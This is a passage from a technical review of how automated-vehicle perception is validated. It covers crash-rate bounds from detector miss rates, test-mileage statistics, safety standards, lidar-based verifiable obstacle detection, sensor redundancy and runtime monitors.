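| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate with margin | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Share of approaches, with margin | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Contribution to P(M ∣ S) | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one dangerous sequence in 10,000 approaches. For the exposure, they assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 m. The vehicle covers 1.11 m per frame, so one moment in 450 ends such an approach, a probability of 0.0022. They set the probability of a crash given the errors to 1. The bound for this situation is therefore

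1 × 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per moment.

At ten moments a second, this allows one crash in about 126 hours. Human drivers on German motorways have a severe crash about once in 130,000 hours, roughly a thousand times less often. The comparison is loose, because the 126-hour figure is a worst-case limit that includes minor collisions at city speeds. But the figure covers only missed detections in one situation, so a complete argument would have to add terms for other situations and other kinds of error.

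### Sixty-seven frames

The detector missed fewer cars in crowded scenes, but these scenes make up 89% of the bound because their sample is small. Three misses in 67 frames are compatible with a much higher true rate, and the binomial formula magnifies the difference. With the measured rates and no margins, the bound would allow one crash in about 21,000 hours, and crowded scenes would contribute less than 1% of it.

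Testers could therefore improve the result without changing the detector. If they tested 1,479 crowded frames and again measured 4.5%, the margin would shrink and the bound would fall to one crash in about 1,100 hours. Engineers can use the method this way to find where more data would help most.

The margin is probably too small. Salay and colleagues calculate it with a formula based on the normal distribution, which they consider adequate for more than 30 frames, but the formula is a poor approximation when there are only three misses. An exact binomial interval at the same confidence level puts the upper limit for crowded scenes at 15.4% instead of 11.0%. The probability of 14 or more misses then rises from 0.2% to 3.7%, and the bound becomes one crash in about eight hours.

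The result also depends heavily on the brakes. A braking limit of 2.86 m/s² is very low for a car on a dry road. By the same calculation, a vehicle that could brake at 6 m/s² would tolerate an interruption of about 0.84 s, so a crash would require at least 18 misses. Even with the original margins, the bound would drop to one crash in about 20,000 hours without any change to the detector.

### When one miss predicts the next

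Like Badithela and colleagues' method, the calculation treats errors in different frames as independent. Salay and colleagues concede that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which a detector tends to miss repeatedly, and propose separate linking expressions for typical and unusual cars. They also consider it reasonable to treat position errors caused by rain as independent, but not those caused by a car's reflective paint, which is the same in every frame.

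Suppose the detector misses 1 in 100 stopped cars every time, in all frames, and misses each of the others in 4.2% of frames. The overall miss rate is still 5.2%, so a test on single frames gives the same result as before. But at least 1% of approaches now contain 14 misses, so the bound becomes one crash in about 75 minutes.

Even if only 1 in 10,000 cars were unusual enough for the detector to miss consistently, those cars alone would double the original bound. To rule that out with 95% confidence, testers would have to test the detector on whole approaches to about 30,000 different stopped cars and find none that it misses from start to finish. KITTI can't provide this evidence, because Salay and colleagues had only 1,546 suitable frames, and some of those probably show the same car.

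Their other assumptions lean towards caution. They count any 14 misses as a crash, even if the misses are scattered over the approach and the tracker never loses the car. If misses were independent, the chance of a run of nine in 55 frames at a miss rate of 11% would be about 1 in 10 million, some 20,000 times lower than the figure in the table. So the method greatly overstates the danger from independent misses and leaves out the linked misses that are more likely to cause a crash. These two errors don't cancel in any predictable way, so the bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ is best read as a demonstration of the method.

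### How much failure-free data a claim needs

Testers can avoid these assumptions by driving enough to bound the failure rate directly. If each trial fails with probability p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. This drops to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n.

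To show that a vehicle has at most one crash in a million hours, testers would need 3 million hours without a crash. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, contains the same formula for distance. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies the formula using an assumed human rate of 1.42 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile. With a target of half that rate and a safety factor of 2, it gets 844 million failure-free miles. At the two million miles a week that Waymo's cars were driving in late 2025, this would take about eight years, during which the software would change many times.

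Testers who decide in advance to accept one crash need about 4.7 million hours of driving instead of 3 million. They can't plan for none and then extend the test if one happens, because that would give a bad system a second chance to pass by luck. Betschinske and colleagues describe sequential tests that let engineers check the results during the test, but these reduce the driving needed mainly when several failures occur. Bayesian statistics can also lower the required hours. With one common starting assumption, the upper limit on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is 1.9/n rather than 3/n, although the vehicle has driven no further. Betschinske and colleagues conclude that switching to Bayesian methods doesn't by itself justify less testing, which seems right.

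Restricting the test to dangerous situations can reduce testing far more, but only if those situations are rare. In the stopped-car example, the vehicle makes 80 approaches an hour. One crash in a million hours is therefore 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per approach, and testers would need 240 million approaches without a failure. They can skip the driving in between, but each approach takes about 5.5 seconds, so the test time falls only from 3 million hours to about 370,000. But if a situation arises once in 1,000 hours, the vehicle is allowed to fail in one case out of 1,000, and 3,000 staged trials can replace the 3 million hours.

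Moving to single frames reduces the required testing the most, but this reduction is also the least trustworthy. If misses are independent, a miss rate of 3.8% per frame keeps the probability of 14 misses below 1.25 × 10⁻⁸. By the 3/n rule, testers could support that rate with about 80 frames without a miss. These 80 frames can replace 240 million approaches only because the formula assumes that a miss in one frame does not change the probability of a miss in the next.

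The same reasoning applies to phantoms. Betschinske and colleagues describe a method for emergency brakes that counts false predictions of a collision, which are more common than false braking. If 1 in 50 false predictions makes the vehicle brake, the allowed rate of false predictions is 50 times the allowed rate of false braking, so testers can check it over a much shorter distance. They still have to measure that fraction, and combining two estimates that each have 97.5% confidence gives a result with only 95% confidence. Recordings from an older vehicle could help, if engineers can show that its sensors would lead to the same mix of false predictions as the new vehicle's.

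Some researchers conclude that test sets can never be large enough. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) compares a tolerable failure rate for road vehicles, 10⁻⁸ per driving hour, with the error rate of the best image classifiers, about 1 in 100 images. This comparison treats every misclassified image as a failure of the car, but in Salay and colleagues' calculation, a vehicle can tolerate a miss rate of several per cent if the misses are scattered. The objection about test set size is much stronger against claims about long runs of misses, which unrelated images can't reveal.

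Even modest targets can require more data than researchers have. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) tests whether the share of wrong detections that a lidar system accepts stays below a target under different conditions. For a target of 1 in 100, its method needs more samples than the validation sets of KITTI and nuScenes contain. The paper also warns that a system can meet such a target by discarding uncertain detections, including correct ones, so it calls for a second target, a minimum share of real cars whose detections must reach the planner.

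### Road hazards combined with perception failures

*Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (Popov, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022), from City, University of London, and Intel, instead models a drive as a series of random jumps between six states. The vehicle starts in normal conditions. When a hazard arises, the vehicle either perceives it correctly or overlooks it. An overlooked hazard can disappear, cause an accident, or be noticed late, which is the fourth state. The fifth state is a false alarm, and the sixth is an accident, where the model stops.

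They took the timing of hazards from the same motorway recordings that Oboril and colleagues used. A hazard arose after about 18 seconds of normal driving and lasted about four seconds. Over 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving, the vehicle therefore meets nearly 1.5 million hazards. These are their results for that period:

| Assumption | Probability of an accident |
|---|---|
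| Overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | Almost 2% |
| Overlooks 5 hazards in 10,000 | 8% |
| Also has an accident in 1 in a million correctly perceived hazards | More than 80% |
| Also has an accident in 2 in a million correctly perceived hazards | Almost 100% |

The last two rows show why the response to a hazard matters so much in this model. The vehicle overlooks only about 150 of the 1.5 million hazards, and the model assumes that nearly all of those 150 end harmlessly. The vehicle can fail to respond to any of the others. An engineer with these numbers should work on the planner and its safety checks before improving the detector.

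That advice depends on the probability that an overlooked hazard leads to an accident, which Popov and colleagues had to assume. They put it at roughly 1 in 10,000, while Salay and colleagues, and Oboril and colleagues, assume that the corresponding errors always lead to an accident. With a probability of 1, the vehicle would have about 150 accidents in the 9,100 hours instead of a 2% chance of a single one. The actual probability for a typical hazard is somewhere in between, since a car less than five seconds from a collision often speeds up or changes lanes. Simulation could narrow this range, and it would probably improve the estimate more than refining the model further.

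Popov and colleagues also found that it made no visible difference whether the vehicle overlooked a hazard for an average of 0.8 or 3.2 seconds. Their model could hardly have shown an effect, because it gives a long delay the same accident probability as a short one. The result is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that engineers don't need to estimate this delay precisely. In the stopped-car example, half a second of interrupted braking separates a safe stop from a crash. False alarms had little effect for a similar reason. The model assumes that at most 1 in 100,000 of them causes an accident.

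They describe the vehicle in the first row as less safe than human drivers, who travel several million kilometres between injuries and hundreds of millions between deaths. A 2% risk over about a million kilometres corresponds to one accident in roughly 60 million km. That is worse than the human rate for deaths but better than the rate for injuries, so the comparison depends on how severe the accidents are, which the model doesn't specify. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* extends the approach to intersections and again finds that perception and planning errors have a large influence, while some other parameters hardly matter. At present, such models are most useful for identifying which parameters need careful measurement.

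### What the standards require as evidence

None of the three main standards gives engineers a ready-made error rate for a detector. Under the 2022 edition of ISO 21448, they have to set an acceptance criterion for each kind of hazardous behaviour, such as braking for no reason. They can base it on several principles, such as the principle that the system must prevent more harm than it causes. They then turn the criterion into a validation target, which is a test with a clear pass mark, and show that their tests cover both known and unknown scenarios.

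An annex to the standard gives an emergency-braking example in which false braking may happen no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Because most false braking doesn't cause a collision, engineers may divide that rate by the probability that it does. If that probability is 1 in 100, the vehicle may brake falsely 100 times as often, and the test distance falls to a hundredth. The annex also splits a failure into a trigger and a response, much as Salay and colleagues do.

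Betschinske and colleagues note that the standard doesn't prescribe a confidence level, and that its example uses 67%. At that level, a system exactly at the limit still passes one time in three. Raising the level to 99% would more than quadruple the required test distance. They reviewed ten ways to reduce test driving, found significant gaps in all of them, and know of no alternative that could fully replace driving on real roads. They also quote a draft of a further ISO document that describes similar amounts of test driving as appropriate for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions and for cars with a supervising driver. The draft's figure is feasible, but it doesn't follow from the statistical calculation, which requires far more driving when nobody is supervising.

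ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds requirements for the neural network and its data. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system, link each one to requirements for the dataset, and test the network alone and as part of the vehicle. They must also monitor it after release and approve it again after every change. This makes it easier to trace a crash to a gap in the training data, but someone still has to choose the allowed error rates.

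Abbaspour and colleagues show how difficult that is. In a proof of concept for the hands-off driving feature described earlier, they require the software to classify the road correctly at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. The software calculates its confidence at least five times a second. If each calculation counts as a classification, 99% accuracy permits about 1,800 errors in ten hours, which conflicts with the limit of one. They also propose comparing test results with a target for the whole vehicle, such as one undesired event in a million kilometres, and tightening the requirements until the vehicle meets it. That comparison would expose the conflict only if the engineers also know how many false classifications lead to an undesired event.

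UL 4600 centres on the safety case as a whole. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. These now include trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), already contained long lists of prompts to help manufacturers avoid overlooking a hazard.

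Salay and colleagues found that several published templates for safety cases do not link the detector's performance to the vehicle's crash rate. One contained both a claim that the vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles and a claim that the detector YOLOv3 correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of images, but it did not show how the second affects the first. Their factorisation provides this link, provided that engineers state how they linked single frames to sequences and how they know that the misses are independent.

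ISO 21448 also requires manufacturers to check after release whether their estimate of the remaining risk was accurate. If a vehicle crashed once every 126 hours, a small test fleet would reveal it within days. Confirming a rate of one crash every million hours would take 1,000 vehicles driving eight hours a day for more than a year without a crash.

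## Independent checks that do not depend on the label

A vehicle that is about to hit something solid should usually brake, whatever the object is. Engineers can therefore add a second, much simpler system that only checks whether the path is clear and uses neither labels nor a neural network. Because its task is narrow, engineers can prove under what conditions it works. A second system can also reduce the test driving a safety claim requires, but only if it rarely fails at the same time as the main detector.

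### What a vehicle must know to avoid a collision

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*, argue that avoiding collisions doesn't require labels. Let O₁ to O_M be the areas that M obstacles occupy. The vehicle is safe if it never enters any of them, which is the same as never entering their union,

O = O₁ ∪ O₂ ∪ … ∪ O_M.

Software that has O doesn't need to identify the obstacles or determine which part of O belongs to which obstacle. However, this assumes that the software has the obstacles' positions at every future moment. It has to predict those positions for a moving object, and the label helps with the prediction.

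Bansal and colleagues reduce detection to finding the distance to the nearest point of each obstacle and a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. Only overestimates of the distance need a strict limit, because underestimating it can't cause a collision with that obstacle. The vehicle can also ignore an obstacle completely hidden behind another one, because a vehicle that avoids a wall also avoids the cars behind it.

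### A lidar algorithm with a guarantee

Bansal and colleagues meet these requirements with Depth Clustering, an existing algorithm that separates lidar points on the road from points on obstacles. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, so each sweep produces columns of points. The algorithm works up each column and calculates the slope between neighbouring points. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on the back of a van. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one pair of points to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point and everything above it in the column as an obstacle.

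Suppose a lidar is 2.18 m above the road and its beams are 0.32° apart. One beam hits the road 28 m ahead, and a box stands at 29 m. The next two beams reach 29 m at heights of 8 cm and 25 cm. If the box is 30 cm high, both beams hit it. The slope between successive points changes from 0° to 5° and then to 90°, so the algorithm detects the box. If the box is 20 cm high, only the lower beam hits it. The 5° change is below the threshold, so the algorithm treats the box as road. A threshold of 4° would detect this box, but the algorithm would also mark a road that steepens by more than 4° as an obstacle.

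The general proof is short. If two beams hit a vertical surface, the slope changes first by some angle α and then by 90° − α. These add up to 90°, so one of them is at least 45°, well above the threshold. If only one beam hits the surface, detection requires α itself to exceed 10°. Bansal and colleagues extend the result to sloping and raised obstacles, hills and small errors in measured distance. All of it depends on three conditions:

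- Every beam that hits something solid within range must return a measurable signal. Smoke, fog, rain and dust can prevent this, as can very reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit it. For the lidar in their tests, this means about 18 cm at a distance of 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. This excludes anything within 6.7 m of the roof lidar, so the vehicle needs extra lidars lower down.

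The guarantee also applies only to obstacles above a minimum height, which stayed below 0.5 m at all distances up to 75 m in their calculations for the roof lidar. The guarantee would still exclude a thin chain across the road, like those in Waymo's recall. At 20 m, beams 0.32° apart are 11 cm apart vertically, so they can pass above and below the chain.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset. They started with 98,224 annotated objects and excluded the 5,194 that were too close, then those with no risk of collision. Of the remaining 7,565, an automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and found no misses. In 153 cases they blamed an annotation that was too large or out of place, and in the other ten the algorithm had split a vehicle into several boxes.

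This supports the proof, but the sample is smaller than it looks because the researchers counted an object again in each frame where it appeared. For example, all ten split detections came from one vehicle in consecutive frames. The researchers also report no count of phantoms, which matters for a system that can apply the brakes.

### Braking when the two detectors disagree

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) runs this algorithm alongside Apollo 5.0, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. The name comes from Simplex, an older design in which a simple, reliable controller takes over from a complex one. Whenever either list of objects changes, a monitor goes through three steps:

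1. For each obstacle that the lidar algorithm reports, it checks whether Apollo's detections cover it.
2. If they don't, it checks whether the obstacle and the vehicle could reach the same place before the vehicle can stop.
3. If they could, it applies the brakes.

If the conditions on the lidar hold, the vehicle will avoid every stationary obstacle above a chosen height that the main detector misses, as long as its speed stays below

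v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL.

Here a is the braking deceleration, L is the longest delay, and D is the distance available for stopping. D is the range at which the algorithm is certain to detect the obstacle, minus a safety margin.

For their simulated vehicle, Bansal and colleagues use a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², a delay of 0.01 s, a margin of 0.1 m and an obstacle 0.75 m high. These values give a speed limit of 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which implies that D is only about 21 m, although the lidar has a range of 100 m. Beyond D, the lidar's 32 beams are too far apart to guarantee detection of an obstacle this low.

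Some of these values are optimistic. In Bansal and colleagues' own measurements, the worst-case computing times of the check add up to 0.048 s. The test on Waymo's data also accepted distances that were too long by up to 10 cm plus 5%, or about 1.2 m at this range. With a margin of that size and the reaction time of 0.3 s used earlier, the limit falls to 15.2 m/s (55 km/h). Weather has a larger effect. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze reduces a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so even with their original values the limit would be 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

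They ran 2,400 simulations with a stationary car 10 to 100 m ahead and starting speeds of 5 to 40 m/s. They hid the car from the main detector's output in a third of the runs. Below the speed limit, those runs had the same outcomes as runs in which the vehicle braked from the start, so the check responded as well as it could have. Above the limit, the check led to more collisions than immediate braking did. All the runs used the same basic scenario, and the guarantee doesn't extend to obstacles moving towards the vehicle.

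The check also addresses only objects that Apollo fails to detect. If a deer jumps in front of the vehicle and Apollo misses it, the monitor brakes. Once Apollo detects the deer, the monitor releases the brakes, even if the vehicle then hits it. Bansal and colleagues defend this because the alternative might be a worse collision with another vehicle.

The paper's survey of fatal crashes caused by undetected obstacles includes the Tempe crash, but Uber's software already had Elaine Herzberg on its object list. A monitor like this one, which looks only for missing objects, would probably not have braked. An emergency brake that responds to anything in the path, including objects the main system has already detected, would have been more useful there.

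The lidar algorithm may be better suited to places where nothing should be in the way. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) uses it for air taxis, comparing the measured distance to the landing pad with the expected distance to check whether something is on the pad.

### Two out of three

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use redundancy mainly to reduce the test data needed. Their target is at most one accident caused by a sensing mistake in 10⁹ hours of driving. Checking this directly would take more than 10⁹ hours of recordings, or a year of driving by 3.3 million cars, which they call unrealistic. They propose that three subsystems, each based on different technology, separately judge whether the situation is dangerous, and that the vehicle follow the majority.

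Suppose each subsystem has a probability p of a safety-critical miss in an hour, and the misses are independent. The vehicle misses the danger if exactly two subsystems miss it or all three do:

P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³,

which is slightly less than 3p². The same formula applies to safety-critical ghosts, so the probability of either mistake is at most 6p². With p = 10⁻⁵, this is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Testers then only have to check each subsystem separately, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that this takes on the order of 10⁵ hours. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 230,000 hours without a failure, compared with 3 billion for the direct test.

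They don't assume complete independence. They allow two subsystems to fail together up to c times as often as independent ones would, which raises the bound for misses to 3cp². But c can be very large. Suppose a share β of each subsystem's misses has a common cause that affects all three. Then

P ≈ βp + 3(1 − β)²p².

Making each subsystem ten times better reduces the first term by only a factor of 10, but the second by a factor of 100. The table shows only the effect on misses.

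| Share of misses common to all three | Probability of a miss per hour, with p = 10⁻⁵ | Improvement over one subsystem | Failure-free hours each subsystem needs to meet 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 33,000 times | 160,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 970 times | 3 million |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 times | 30 million |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 times | 300 million |

A common share of 1% corresponds to a c of about 1,000. With p = 10⁻⁵, the vehicle meets the target only if fewer than 1 in 14,000 misses are common. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would need to record about 43,000 misses by one subsystem and find that the others shared none of them. At one miss per 100,000 hours, that would take 4.3 billion hours, longer than testing the whole vehicle directly. Engineers therefore have to base their argument for independence on how the sensors work.

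Weast proposes two channels, one with cameras and one with radar and lidar. If each fails once in 10,000 hours, he calculates that both fail together once in 100 million hours. He calls this 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but by his own figure of one injury crash per 50,000 hours of human driving, it is 2,000 times safer. If 1% of the failures are common to both channels, they fail together about once in 1 million hours, and the vehicle is only 20 times safer.

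Triple redundancy, which the Boeing 777 uses for flight control, is also too expensive for cars, according to *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020). Its design instead compares the main system with a simpler channel that has fewer sensors of its own. As a last resort, another channel stops the vehicle without using any sensors. Fu and colleagues proved five safety requirements for a model of the logic that switches between these modes, but the proof can't show how often the simpler channel misses an object.

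### Whether different sensors fail together

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors make different mistakes. They expect fog, for example, to make cameras miss objects and lidar report objects that aren't there. Radar works in bad weather but can report irrelevant metal objects, while cameras have the opposite strengths and weaknesses.

That is only partly right, because fog can also prevent lidar beams from returning, as Bansal and colleagues point out. A camera and a lidar could then both miss a stopped car and outvote a radar that detects it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that the affected sensors would make the vehicle drive slowly in heavy fog. This would reduce the danger, provided the vehicle recognises the fog in time.

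*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) concludes that engineers can't assume neural networks are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. However, its tests included digits viewed from different directions, and the paper cautions that the results don't directly apply to cameras, lidar and radar.

Some faults affect the system whatever mix of sensors it has. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives frozen or delayed frames and calibration faults as examples. In a calibration fault, each sensor appears healthy but the software combines their positions wrongly. A 1° error in a sensor's assumed direction makes the software place an object 50 m away about 0.9 m to the side. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failure conditions it covers rather than by the number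 of sensors. It also notes that perception can be adequate overall but insufficient in one area around the vehicle. For example, a car with three kinds of sensor facing forwards may have only one that covers a cyclist beside it.

Training can also cause different networks to make the same error. If annotators leave an unusual trailer out of the training data for all three networks, all three may learn to ignore it. Depth Clustering avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from examples, which is a good reason to pair it with a neural detector.

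### Learned monitors and occupancy prediction

A runtime monitor estimates during the drive whether the detector is failing. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) describes a monitor that uses a lidar detector's internal signals over several frames to predict whether it has missed an object. On nuScenes, the monitor scored a frame with a miss above one without a miss 70.4% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a monitor that used single frames and 50% for guessing. When set to catch 95% of failures, it also raised an alarm in 75.9% of cases without a failure, which is too often for a vehicle to brake at every alarm. The monitor also depends on the detector, whose internal signals are unlikely to reveal a pedestrian if no lidar beam hits her.

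*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) predicts collisions instead, using signals from several parts of Apollo. This is closer to the hazard, because a harmless miss needs no alarm. In simulated city and motorway driving, the monitor found up to 37.8 percentage points more of the dangerous frames than the comparison monitors, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The median warning came 2.8 to 4.2 seconds ahead. This is usually enough, since a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h can stop in 2.3 seconds by braking at 6 m/s². But at ten frames a second, a 5% rate means one false alarm every two seconds on average. The monitor would need a further test, such as requiring several alarms in a row, before it could control the brakes.

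Occupancy prediction is another way to detect obstacles without relying on their labels. A neural network divides the space around the vehicle into small cells and estimates which ones contain something solid, whatever its class. Unlike Depth Clustering, an occupancy network can work from camera images alone. But it learns from examples, so engineers can't derive a simple minimum height above which it is certain to detect an obstacle. If it shares cameras and network layers with the main detector, it may miss the same obstacles, such as a person in a dark coat. It is a better safeguard if it has its own sensors and training data.

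### Bags, kerbs and signs

A check that doesn't use the label can't distinguish a plastic bag from a rock of the same size and shape. The lidar detects points from both, so the vehicle brakes for both. Smoke can also make the vehicle brake if it reflects enough light to look solid.

A check that does not use the label also cannot predict that a pedestrian will step into the road. A vehicle driving at 50 km/h and braking at 7.5 m/s² takes 1.85 seconds to stop. In that time, a person who starts from rest and accelerates at 2 m/s² can move 3.4 m. To allow for this without identifying which objects are people, the check has to treat every post and litter bin within 3.4 m of the path as a possible collision. If it instead treats stationary objects as fixed, it can't respond to a stationary pedestrian until that person moves.

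A check that does not use labels cannot interpret signs or signals. It detects a traffic light only as a pole beside the road, whatever its colour, and a closed lane as free space between two cones. The vehicle still needs the main detector for these, so wrong labels remain a problem.

Adding a check also creates more opportunities for phantoms. Suppose each system has a probability p of missing a danger and q of reporting a false one, and the errors are independent:

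| When the vehicle brakes | Missed dangers | Phantoms |
|---|---|---|
| One system reports a danger | p | q |
| Either of two systems does | p² | 2q |
| Both of two systems do | 2p | q² |
| At least two of three do | 3p² | 3q² |

The values are approximations that hold for small p and q. Weast's two channels achieve p² only if the vehicle brakes when either one reports a danger, which doubles the rate of phantoms. If q is 10⁻⁴ per hour for each channel, a vehicle would brake for a phantom once in 5,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive eight hours a day would do so more than once a day.

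Perception Simplex has the same weakness. In a simulated drive past a car in the next lane, it caused some extra braking even though the researchers had inserted no fault. Bansal and colleagues also report that phantoms made some vehicles brake before there was a good reason to, which helped them stop in time at speeds above the guaranteed limit.

Driving more slowly gives the vehicle time to rule out some phantoms. Suppose it is travelling at 13 m/s (47 km/h) when the check detects an obstacle 21 m ahead. After a reaction time of 0.3 s, the vehicle could brake gently at 2 m/s² for half a second while the lidar makes five more sweeps. If the obstacle is still there, the vehicle could then brake at 7.5 m/s² and stop after a total of about 20 m. If the obstacle has disappeared, the vehicle has slowed by only 1 m/s, and a driver following it has barely had to react.
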